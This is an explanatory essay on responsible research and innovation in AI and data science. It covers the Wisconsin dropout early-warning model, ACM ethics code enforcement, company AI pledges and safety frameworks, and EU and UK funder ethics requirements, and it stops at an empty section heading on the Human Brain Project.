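# Responsible research and innovation in data science and AI: the mechanisms tried and where they fall short

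## What responsible research and innovation asks of AI researchers

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach in which researchers and funders anticipate the social effects of research, involve the people affected, and adjust the work in response. The term comes from European science policy, where it became common around 2010, and many writers shorten it to "responsible innovation". Traditional research ethics mainly protects the people being studied, while RRI also covers everyone affected by the results.

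Research organisations in data science and artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to meet this demand with measures such as codes of ethics, review committees, impact assessments, statements attached to conference papers, and company ethics boards. Some of these came from medicine and genetics, where it is usually clearer who is at risk and from what. How well they transfer depends partly on what responsible research and innovation means, which has never been fully settled.

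### From the Human Genome Project to Horizon 2020

In October 1988 James Watson, first director of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced at a press conference that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. The resulting programme was called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), it aimed to find problems and work out solutions before new genetic knowledge reached health care. Applicants could propose work on discrimination by insurers and employers, the privacy of genetic information, or the history of eugenics. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that ELSI grants began at 3% of the genome centre's annual budget and rose to 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993.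 The set-aside still exists and was worth $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

ELSI had money but no authority over the science. Questions about the genome project's basic priorities were officially outside its remit, which worried the programme's early critics, according to *We have never been ELSI researchers*. In 1996 Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired ELSI's working group, resigned in protest at interference after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Collins answered that the group needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be autonomous and asked why the money should be split 95 to 5 between sequencing and social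 consequences rather than equally.

Europe followed in 1994 with ELSA, which replaced "implications" with "aspects" because the older word suggested a straight line from science to its consequences. According to REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, the European Commission held an expert meeting in March 2011 and announced later that year that it would organise European research around RRI under its Horizon 2020 funding programme. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted the same vocabulary. The change of name carried the claim, explained in *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown*, that responsibility belongs in the setting of research agendas and cannot wait until someone applies the findings.

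René von Schomberg, a Commission official and early advocate of RRI, defined it as "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive", with the goal of making innovation and its marketable products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. In *Adapt or perish*, Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) disputed the claim that RRI was new. They argued that ELSA researchers already worked early in projects and with outside stakeholders, and that RRI added an emphasis on jobs, competitiveness and partnership with industry. They also objected that funders had introduced the label before it had a stable meaning. Their evidence consists of definitions and policy texts, so it cannot show how RRI projects work in practice.

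RRI's own proponents, though, agree that the concept is vague. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues conceded in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that it "lacks definition and clarity". A decade later, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed just over 300 articles from the field's own journal in *Responsible innovation scholarship* and still described the concept as underdetermined and contested, although they consider that openness a strength. It makes laboratories harder to evaluate, because an organisation can say it practises RRI and mean almost anything by it.

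### Four dimensions and one dropout model

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten made the idea more specific in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), which sets out the four dimensions of anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Genus and Stirling (2018) review these dimensions in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Anticipation means exploring a technology's possible effects, intended or not, without claiming to predict them. Reflexivity means examining the purposes and assumptions behind the work. Inclusion means bringing in the views of the public and affected groups, and responsiveness is the capacity to change direction as a result.

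Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) illustrates what responsible research and innovation involves for data scientists. The state's Department of Public Instruction in the United States ran this statistical model from 2012 to 2023 to score students on their risk of not finishing high school. It gave each incoming high-school student a number and a colour, with red for high risk. Its inputs included test scores, attendance, disciplinary records, family income and race.

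Anticipation would have begun with examining the model's mistakes. When DEWS predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, according to *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023), from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. Yet *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025), which draws on nearly a decade of data, found that the system sorted students accurately by dropout risk. Both findings can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students will fail to graduate on time, and the model flags 240 students, including 65 of those 100. It is wrong about the other 175 it flags, or 73%. But 27% of the flagged students fail to graduate on time, compared with less than 5% of the rest. A researcher who reports only how well the model ranks students therefore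 leaves out how often its flags are wrong.

The false alarm rate also differed by race. It was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students, according to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, a summary of The Markup's investigation. The investigation also raised the possibility that the labels lowered teachers' opinions of the students who received them. A development team can estimate error rates by group from the records of past cohorts, before any school sees a score. The effect on teachers is harder to foresee, and measuring it would have required a trial with teachers.

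Reflexivity requires researchers to question a project's purpose, including why they should predict dropout at all. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecast of a student's performance helps the student only if someone then acts, for instance by providing tutoring or financial support. The strongest predictors of dropout include failed courses and falling grades, but *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) notes that a model can identify who will leave without showing why, or what a school could do to prevent it. A team that measures its success by accuracy can finish and publish the project without encountering either problem.

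Mia Townsend, who co-founded the Black Student Union at a Wisconsin high school, learned about DEWS when a reporter contacted her. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), she said that the state should stop labelling children and use the information to improve conditions in "higher-risk" areas, such as the schools she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee. Hers is only one student's view, but it illustrates what inclusion can contribute. She wanted the analysis to focus on schools instead of individual students, rather than a more accurate model, and a team can easily accommodate that request only before it builds the system.

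The Wisconsin case looks weakest on responsiveness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Without those records, the department could not easily learn which responses helped. Privacy International's summary mentions research from the University of California, Berkeley, that found no improvement in graduation prospects for students labeled "high risk". A responsive department would have logged each intervention, compared outcomes, and decided in advance what result would lead it to redesign or withdraw the model.

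### Three kinds of ethical risk

Discussions of "ethics" in AI research often conflate three problems. *Looking before we leap* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, separates them.

Research-process harm is harm to people caused by the way a study is conducted, such as a leak of students' disciplinary records in a dropout study. The usual safeguard is a research ethics committee (REC), known in the United States as an institutional review board, which examines consent, privacy and safety before a study begins.

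Research integrity concerns whether the work is honest, transparent and reproducible. A team that hid its model's false alarms, or tested the model on the same students whose data had trained it and reported the result as a forecast, would fail on integrity even if it had protected every student's record. Checking for such failures falls mostly to peer reviewers, after the research is complete.

Societal impact covers how the results later affect groups or society, including through misuse. One example is a red label that changes how a teacher treats a student. Of the three, this is RRI's main concern, and ethics committees have traditionally had neither the remit nor the capacity to track it. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists several controversial projects that passed institutional ethics review, including image-recognition systems that supposedly detected homosexuality or criminality from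 pictures of people.

Those image studies also suggest that scientific and societal problems overlap. If a face does not reveal criminality, a paper claiming that it does is bad science, and it becomes a social danger when a police force believes it. Better peer review would therefore prevent some societal harm, but it would not stop someone from using a system that works as described to persecute people.

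### Why data science and AI strain the older safeguards

The codes behind committee review grew out of medical experiments. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 requires consent from a volunteer who is competent, informed and able to understand what is involved. The Declaration of Helsinki adds that the person must know about the right to withdraw. Both are written for research in which the researcher and the participant deal with each other directly. A student in the DEWS database is a data subject, a person whose data researchers use, often without any contact. Nobody asks the student for consent at the start of the study, and it is unclear what withdrawal would mean once the student's record has been used to train a model.

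Much AI research uses public datasets or repurposes old ones instead of collecting new data, and many ethics guidelines exempt such work because it falls outside their definition of human-subjects research. The exemption makes some sense if the only danger is a new intrusion on the people in the data, but much less for societal impact, which depends on what the finished model does and hardly at all on whether the data were already public. Unexamined assumptions in a dataset can also pass into every product built on it, and the Ada Lovelace Institute calls this build-up "ethical debt".

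The speed of commercialization adds to the difficulty. The first commercial products that generate images from written descriptions appeared less than a year after the initial research of 2020 and 2021. A committee that reviews a proposal only once, before work starts, finishes long before anyone knows what the product will be. Companies may also be selling products based on a published method before critics have finished studying it.

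The methods are also general, so the decision trees and neural networks that predict dropout can rank loan applicants or prisoners seeking parole. Someone who improves such a technique has no particular school or bank in mind, and can say that it has too many applications to assess. The people who deploy it can reply that they only used a standard published tool. Both have a point, but as a result nobody may assess the applications.

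### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Wisconsin fits this pattern, because the large evaluation of DEWS used nearly ten years of data, and by 2023 at least eight other states were building similar systems.

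The dilemma does not hold in every case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial countries have controlled many technological dangers, often late but well enough. New factories and engines emit pollutants whose behaviour chemists already understand. Civil aviation stays safe through redundant equipment and ingrained routine. Risks from the conduct of research have also proved relatively manageable, which is consistent with ethics committees coping best with harm of that kind. Control is harder when the cause of harm is newly discovered, when the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or when a capability is diffuse and poorly defined.

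Many effects of AI research are hard to predict because they depend on how people use it, and general-purpose methods have many uses. A score that estimates a student's risk of dropping out, for example, can help or hurt the student depending on what a teacher does with it. But leaks of personal data and error rates that differ by race are familiar problems that a team can look for from the start of a project. The difficulty of predicting other effects doesn't excuse researchers from checking for these.

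Much of Collingridge's advice was to keep options open and to prefer technologies that tolerate error and remain easy to correct, rather than simply to try harder to foresee their effects. For a dropout model, that could mean a trial in a few districts, with an end date, while school counsellors keep their own way of spotting students in trouble. Genus and Stirling argue that writers on RRI cite Collingridge's dilemma constantly but engage far less with the rest of his thinking. They find that these writers tend to neglect accountability and say little about differences in power. A research team could work through all four dimensions of RRI in good faith, hear every objection, and still release the system unchanged.

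### Six questions for every mechanism

A mechanism's ability to change the course of research depends on details that the word "responsible" does not specify. The six questions below identify those details. They were written for this reference and do not come from a published standard.

1. What triggers it? A review that starts only when a study has human participants will miss most work on existing datasets.
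2. When does it act? Changing the question is cheap at the proposal stage, but the effects are clearer after release.
3. What power does it have? It may only offer advice, or it may be able to demand changes, withhold money or stop the work.
4. Who sits on it? A panel made up of the researchers' own colleagues is likely to overlook things that a student in Milwaukee would notice.
5. What does it publish? Outsiders cannot judge decisions that they are not allowed to read.
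6. Does anyone check afterwards? Wisconsin scored its students for eleven years without systematically recording what schools did with the scores.

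## Codes of ethics and published principles

In theory, a code of ethics works in three steps. An organisation writes down its members' duties, the members learn them, and anyone who breaks them faces a sanction. The best-known code in computing, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with more than 100,000 members, has all three steps. Many of the AI principles that companies and governments have since published include only the first step.

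### How ACM enforces its code

ACM adopted its first code in 1972 and published the current version in 2018, the first update since 1992. Members must treat the public good as "the central concern" of their professional work and take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure. The code therefore formally covers societal impact, which ethics committees have mostly not addressed. Its final principle is to treat violations as "inconsistent with membership in the ACM".

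ACM enforces its code through complaints. Under the procedure in force in 2022, a complaint must normally be filed within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics can decline a case, for example if another institution has a stronger interest in it. Otherwise an inquiry follows, and the chair may recommend anything from a letter of admonishment to a publishing ban or expulsion. If the member objects, the case goes either to ACM's Council, where a penalty needs votes from three-fourths of all Council members, or to a panel of three, where it needs two votes. Appeals used to go to ACM's president and now go to a separate committee.

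The 180-day limit on complaints suits cases of plagiarism better than cases of societal impact. For example, The Markup published its findings on Wisconsin's dropout model only in the model's last year of use. The chair may accept late complaints, but a student harmed by a model would first have to find out who built it and whether that person belonged to ACM.

ACM receives only 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code, of which 2 to 5 are within the code's scope and have enough evidence to investigate, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023). The total is at most one complaint a year for every 10,000 members. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said of discipline under the previous code that "it didn't happen a lot", in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). The low numbers may mean that members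 behave well, though ACM's separate rules on publishing, which cover offences such as plagiarism, draw about 100 complaints a year, so people in computing do report one another when the offence is familiar and easy to prove.

Communications of the ACM describes two cases, which also have little to do with societal impact. In the first, a real case, ACM expelled a member for scientific misconduct and uncovered a ring of researchers who had colluded in peer review. The second is a hypothetical case of sexual harassment at a conference. ACM keeps most proceedings confidential, and when a committee proposed telling more people about serious violations, the society's lawyers warned of a significant risk of defamation claims. The secrecy protects people who have made amends, but it also keeps members from learning from past decisions what a phrase like "the public good" requires of them, and ACM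 offers hypothetical case studies instead.

Expulsion from the ACM is a mild penalty compared with those in medicine or law, because nobody needs ACM membership to write software. The code also does not bind a member's employer, who usually decides what to build.

### An experiment with the ACM code

Even a code with weak sanctions could be useful if it changed how people think about a decision. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, adapting a 1998 experiment on business students.

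Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other half that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from real questions that programmers had posted on the website Stack Exchange. In one, the choice was between copying company code to a personal hard drive to keep working at home and staying late at the office.

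The researchers compared the two groups' answers on each vignette and found no statistically significant difference among either students or professionals. They also tracked whether the students had opened the code of ethics or spent at least thirty seconds on the briefing page. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

In some vignettes, the code could make little difference because nearly everyone chose the same answer without it. On the hard-drive question, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay at the office, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it. Other questions divided people more. In another vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code picked the first option, compared with 50% of the control group. But the study made 22 such comparisons, so one gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the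 difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this.

The experiment could reliably detect only large effects. A standard calculation suggests that, with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the code would have had to shift answers by roughly 25 to 30 percentage points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the effect, even before the correction. For the students, the shift would have had to be larger still. A code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this study would probably have missed its effect. McNamara and colleagues name sample size as a limitation.

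The control group had also just read that their company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general reminder, and both may have helped. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and they answered in private, with no deadline and no manager waiting. It also tested only a single reading of the code. Someone who has discussed a code at work for years, or who fears a sanction, might behave differently.

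It is reasonable to conclude only that handing developers the ACM code just before a decision has no large effect on what they say they would do. Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. In a 2018 NC State press release, McNamara's co-author Emerson Murphy-Hill still called maintaining the code "an admirable thing for ACM to do".

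Two smaller findings may be more useful. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that ACM had a code, although 100 of them considered ethical behaviour important for success in an organisation. Most of the developers had therefore never taken the second step, learning the duties. The students were given a vignette that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the students who mentioned the scandal said they would build such software, and those who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that teaching through well-known cases might work better than a code. However, this part of the study was not randomised, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

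### Principles from companies and governments

*Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) cites a count of more than 160 sets of ethical principles for AI proposed by governments, industry bodies and universities. These differ from the ACM code mainly in what happens after publication.

| Document | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Code of Ethics (2018) | Individual ACM members | ACM's ethics committee and Council | Admonishment up to expulsion |
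| A company's own AI principles | The company, for as long as it keeps them | The company | None from outside, apart from bad publicity |
| Voluntary commitments to the White House (2023) | Companies that signed | Nobody | None |
| Safety frameworks under California law (2026) | The largest AI developers | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |

The ACM code binds individuals, who rarely control their employer's plans. Company principles bind the employer itself, but the employer also judges whether it has complied. Critics call it ethics washing when principles improve a company's reputation and change nothing else. Checking for this requires comparing the company's promises with its conduct.

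### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft, and to research risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well all 16 companies kept these commitments.

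The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text of the pledges. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, using documents the companies published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about 76% of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

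Companies scored lowest, on average, on the commitment to secure model weights. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it scores Palantir zero in the text and full marks in the table. With either score, most of the companies had published nothing that met any of the three indicators.

A low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company with excellent security that it never discussed would score zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible.

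The method can also be too generous. The average score for watermarking (marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them) was 92%, partly because companies that make no such products passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company did, so Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

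The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect what sort of company signed early, and OpenAI might have scored nearly as well without signing. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

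At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Eight of the 20 companies that had signed by late 2025 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This 40% failure rate is poor, since publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep and to check.

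*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks published by twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this was a high standard for a young industry. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

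Many of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, which makes the commitments hard to break. They also often leave unclear who makes the final decision. The study graded only the commitments in the documents, and companies may do more or less than this in practice.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to judge conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators that June, using public information and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute had to rely largely on what companies said about themselves.

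The grades also depend on who is grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add their own safety controls. The institute's record of which pledges companies have dropped is easier to check than these disputed grades, since anyone can compare the old text with the new.

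### Withdrawing a pledge

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change in a blog post by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. The new version keeps a general commitment to international law and human rights.

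The employees whose protest had led to the list had no vote on this change, and no outside body could hold Google to the earlier text. The change replaced a specific ban, which a reader could have checked against a contract, with a general standard, and Google decides what that standard permits.

According to the Future of Life Institute, between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military applications, and they and Google DeepMind weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. There is a serious argument for this condition, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the companies knew they had competitors when they made the pledges, and a pledge adds little to ordinary business judgement if a company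 keeps it only when doing so carries no disadvantage.

Revising a principle can be right, especially one written before anyone understood the technology. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification. Outsiders need a way to tell an honest correction from a retreat, and companies could provide one with little effort by publishing a dated record of changes with reasons.

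Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon, as recounted by the Future of Life Institute, show that a company can keep to a stated limit, but that the limit may cover little. The company refused a demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

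### The case for codes

Defenders of codes can accept much of this criticism. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that principles alone cannot make AI ethical, but they may still help even if he is right, and people who write codes seldom claim more than that.

A code can offer a shared vocabulary, so that an engineer in one company and a regulator in another country mean roughly the same thing by "fairness" or "safety". The evidence that codes achieve this is weak. Two researchers who read the White House commitments closely, using a rubric, still disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and they blamed much of the disagreement on the wording. Wang and colleagues ask, for example, what would count as satisfactory protection of children, which the pledge does not specify. People who use the same word may not discover that they disagree about its meaning until they have to apply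 it to a case.

A code can also protect employees who object. It is easier to tell a manager "our principles rule this out" than "I think this is wrong". The vignette experiment did not test this use, since every participant decided alone and nobody pushed back. Some of the Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. A code would have helped them only if the company, or someone with power over it, had felt bound by it. ACM treats retaliation against a member who reports a violation as a breach of its code, which may restrain a manager who belongs to ACM but cannot give anyone their job back. At Google, an employee who objected to a weapons project in 2024 could point to the company's published list, but could no longer do so a year later.

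The strongest defence of voluntary principles is that they make later legislation easier. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies had already begun writing such frameworks voluntarily, so legislators could build on an existing practice.

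In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that commits it to assessing each new model in four risk categories, including loss of control, and assigning a tier from one to three in each. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under a separate internal framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no category for loss of control.

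A watchdog could make this accusation because the promise was specific. If OpenAI had written that it would assess risks "as appropriate", the watchdog would have had no violation to allege. The law largely lets companies decide what their rules contain and penalises them for breaking those rules, so it gives them a reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Regulators could remove the incentive to be vague by setting minimum contents for frameworks, as the European Union has begun to do in the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act.

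## Funders' requirements and ethicists inside research projects

A research funder, unlike a professional society, can refuse to pay for a project before it starts. In the 2010s the European Union and Britain's public funders used this power to make responsible research and innovation a condition of grants. They also paid ethicists and social scientists to work inside technical projects. The grant conditions applied to thousands of projects, but many researchers barely noticed them. The ethicists worked with far fewer teams and sometimes changed what those teams did.

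### The six keys and the AREA framework

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, had a budget of nearly €80 billion. The European Commission made RRI a "cross-cutting issue", which every part of the programme was supposed to address, and divided it into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics, and governance. *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) explains that officials built the keys on the Commission's existing policies to win support within it.

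The keys are easier to check than the four dimensions of Stilgoe and his co-authors. A funder can count the women on a team or see whether its papers are free to read. But a team building a model to predict which students will drop out could do well on both without discussing whether schools need it.

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) stayed closer to the four dimensions. Under its AREA framework, researchers should anticipate effects, reflect on their aims, engage with other people and act on what they learn. A later version, AREA Plus, adds prompts about the process, product, purpose and people involved. This approach can address a project's purpose, but reviewers have to judge the quality of a team's reflection from a paragraph or two in a proposal.

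Supporters of RRI also wanted it for conflicting reasons. *SUPER MoRRI Final Report* (Lindner, Woolley and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups. Some supporters thought technology was out of control and hoped RRI would slow it down. Others thought technology was heading in the right direction but was being slowed by distrustful citizens, so they wanted RRI to win those citizens' trust. A third group wanted better collaboration between science and society. A funder who wants to build trust may be content with a public lecture, but that would do little for supporters who want to slow technology down.

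### How far Horizon 2020 projects took it up

In *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) traced RRI from policy documents to individual projects. They reviewed programme papers, interviewed 257 people and searched the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for 10 to 12 keywords for each RRI key. RRI was present in the strategy documents, less prominent in the calls for proposals and largely absent from the criteria evaluators used to choose among proposals. Applicants with limited space therefore had little reason to write about RRI.

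The Commission had by then put €1.88 billion, a little over 2% of the programme's budget, into more than 1,100 projects related to RRI. Yet in an earlier survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, cited by Novitzky and colleagues, the vast majority did not know the concept. That doesn't make them irresponsible, as Novitzky and colleagues acknowledge, and a keyword search will miss good work described in other words. These caveats do less to explain the missing evaluation criteria.

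Tabarés and colleagues examined eight of the programme's 19 lines in more detail, with 112 interviews. Only the line for food and agriculture carried RRI from its general programme through to its evaluation criteria. The line for industrial technologies, which had about €13 billion and covered information technology, mentioned the term only sporadically. The European Research Council, which had another €13 billion for basic research, did not use it at all. Some interviewees who discussed the council saw RRI as a threat to its rule of funding research on scientific excellence alone.

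In practice, the keys also took on narrower meanings. Gender equality often came to mean the number of women on the team, and ethics meant consent forms and data management plans. In security research, the "citizens" whom projects engaged were practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. An adviser to applicants for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants, which support researchers' training and mobility, said that proposals mainly discussed communication rather than "actually letting stakeholders influence research". Evaluators in that programme were told not to look at ethical issues, which a separate panel handled.

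There were exceptions in environmental research, where some official project reviews praised work on RRI. One interviewee reported that this encouraged other partners to involve stakeholders in their next proposals. This is a single account, but it fits the finding about incentives, because researchers responded when the funder considered RRI in judging their work.

SUPER MoRRI, the EU's later project for monitoring RRI, surveyed 4,180 researchers in 45 countries. Lindner and colleagues report that about two-thirds had interacted with each type of non-academic partner in at least a few of their projects. This result looks much better than the earlier findings, but its charts show a sample of only 122. The survey question also only asked about contact, and a partner who attends a meeting may have no influence on the research.

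Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027) puts much less emphasis on RRI. Lindner and colleagues suggest that fear of falling behind other economies displaced it. They add that its supporters failed to ally with people who wanted research to address problems such as climate change, and that the official RRI keys left out sustainability and justice. These explanations are informed guesses by people who spent years monitoring RRI, and nobody has tested them against one another. Ethics review remains, with its own article in the regulation that established Horizon Europe.

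### The ethics appraisal, step by step

A European university applying to Horizon Europe for money to build a dropout model like Wisconsin's would begin with a self-assessment. The applicants would answer yes-or-no questions in nine categories, including humans, personal data and AI, and consider whether anyone could misuse the results. For any "yes", they would have to describe the issue and how they planned to deal with it, in two sections currently limited to 5,000 characters each, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

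Fernandez-Ranada (2026), in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation for applicants, counts people as research participants if researchers observe them or if the research may influence them in any way. This definition is broader than those that let much work on existing datasets avoid committee review. Applicants would probably have to tick "humans" even if they only used existing school records.

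Two ethics experts screen each proposal shortlisted on its scientific merits, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). They can clear it, require the team to appoint an independent ethics adviser, or send it to a full assessment if the issues are serious or complex. Fernandez-Ranada's examples of such issues include profiling people, data mining and collecting data automatically from websites, so a proposal for a model that profiles schoolchildren would be a strong candidate for full assessment.

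At least four outside experts carry out the full assessment. They can clear the proposal, ask for more information, or set requirements that become obligations in the grant agreement. They can declare a proposal ethically unacceptable, which bars it from EU funding, only after a second assessment. Once a project is running, the Commission can order ethics checks, reviews or audits, and the researchers must report any substantial new issue.

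In principle this mechanism is powerful, because it applies before the money arrives, can stop an unacceptable project and allows for later checks. It also covers some societal impact, since the presentation's examples of misuse include surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. But the experts start from the applicants' own account of the risks. They also see the proposal only after other evaluators have ranked its science, so the procedure does little to help a more responsible project beat its competitors.

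### Requirements for AI projects in 2026

The form's question on AI covers "development, deployment and/or use", according to the European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial Intelligence*, so both a biologist who runs a ready-made model and a computer scientist who builds one must answer it. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains that the scope is this broad because the way people deploy a system can change its ethical characteristics. Applicants must also consider whether their system could stigmatise or discriminate against people, and explain how they will prevent this. Fernandez-Ranada recommends checking algorithms for bias during detailed development, while the team can still change them.

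According to a presentation on the ethics rules (Karatzas, 2022), scientific evaluators must assess technical robustness, which includes accuracy, security and reproducibility, as part of the excellence criterion. The ethics experts then take the evaluators' view into account. A team that ignored its model's false alarms could therefore lose marks, whereas teams rarely lost marks for neglecting RRI under Horizon 2020.

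In 2023 and again in 2025, Eureka added material on the EU's AI Act to *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), its guide for applicants to the Eurostars funding programme. The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, so for many university projects the grant conditions impose duties that the Act does not.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body that includes EPSRC, takes a more general approach. In the ethics and RRI section of its standard application form, applicants from any field describe the issues their work raises and how they will manage them, or explain why there are none. UKRI also funds research on responsible AI, including the BRAID programme, which has £15.9 million for 2022 to 2028 to bring the arts and humanities into the field (Tollon and Vallor, 2025, *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*). Tollon and Vallor, who work on BRAID, warn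 that companies have had weaker commercial incentives to develop AI responsibly since products based on large language models arrived in 2022. If they are right, conditions on public grants matter more, though those conditions do not apply to work that companies fund themselves.

### Ethicists in the Human Brain Project

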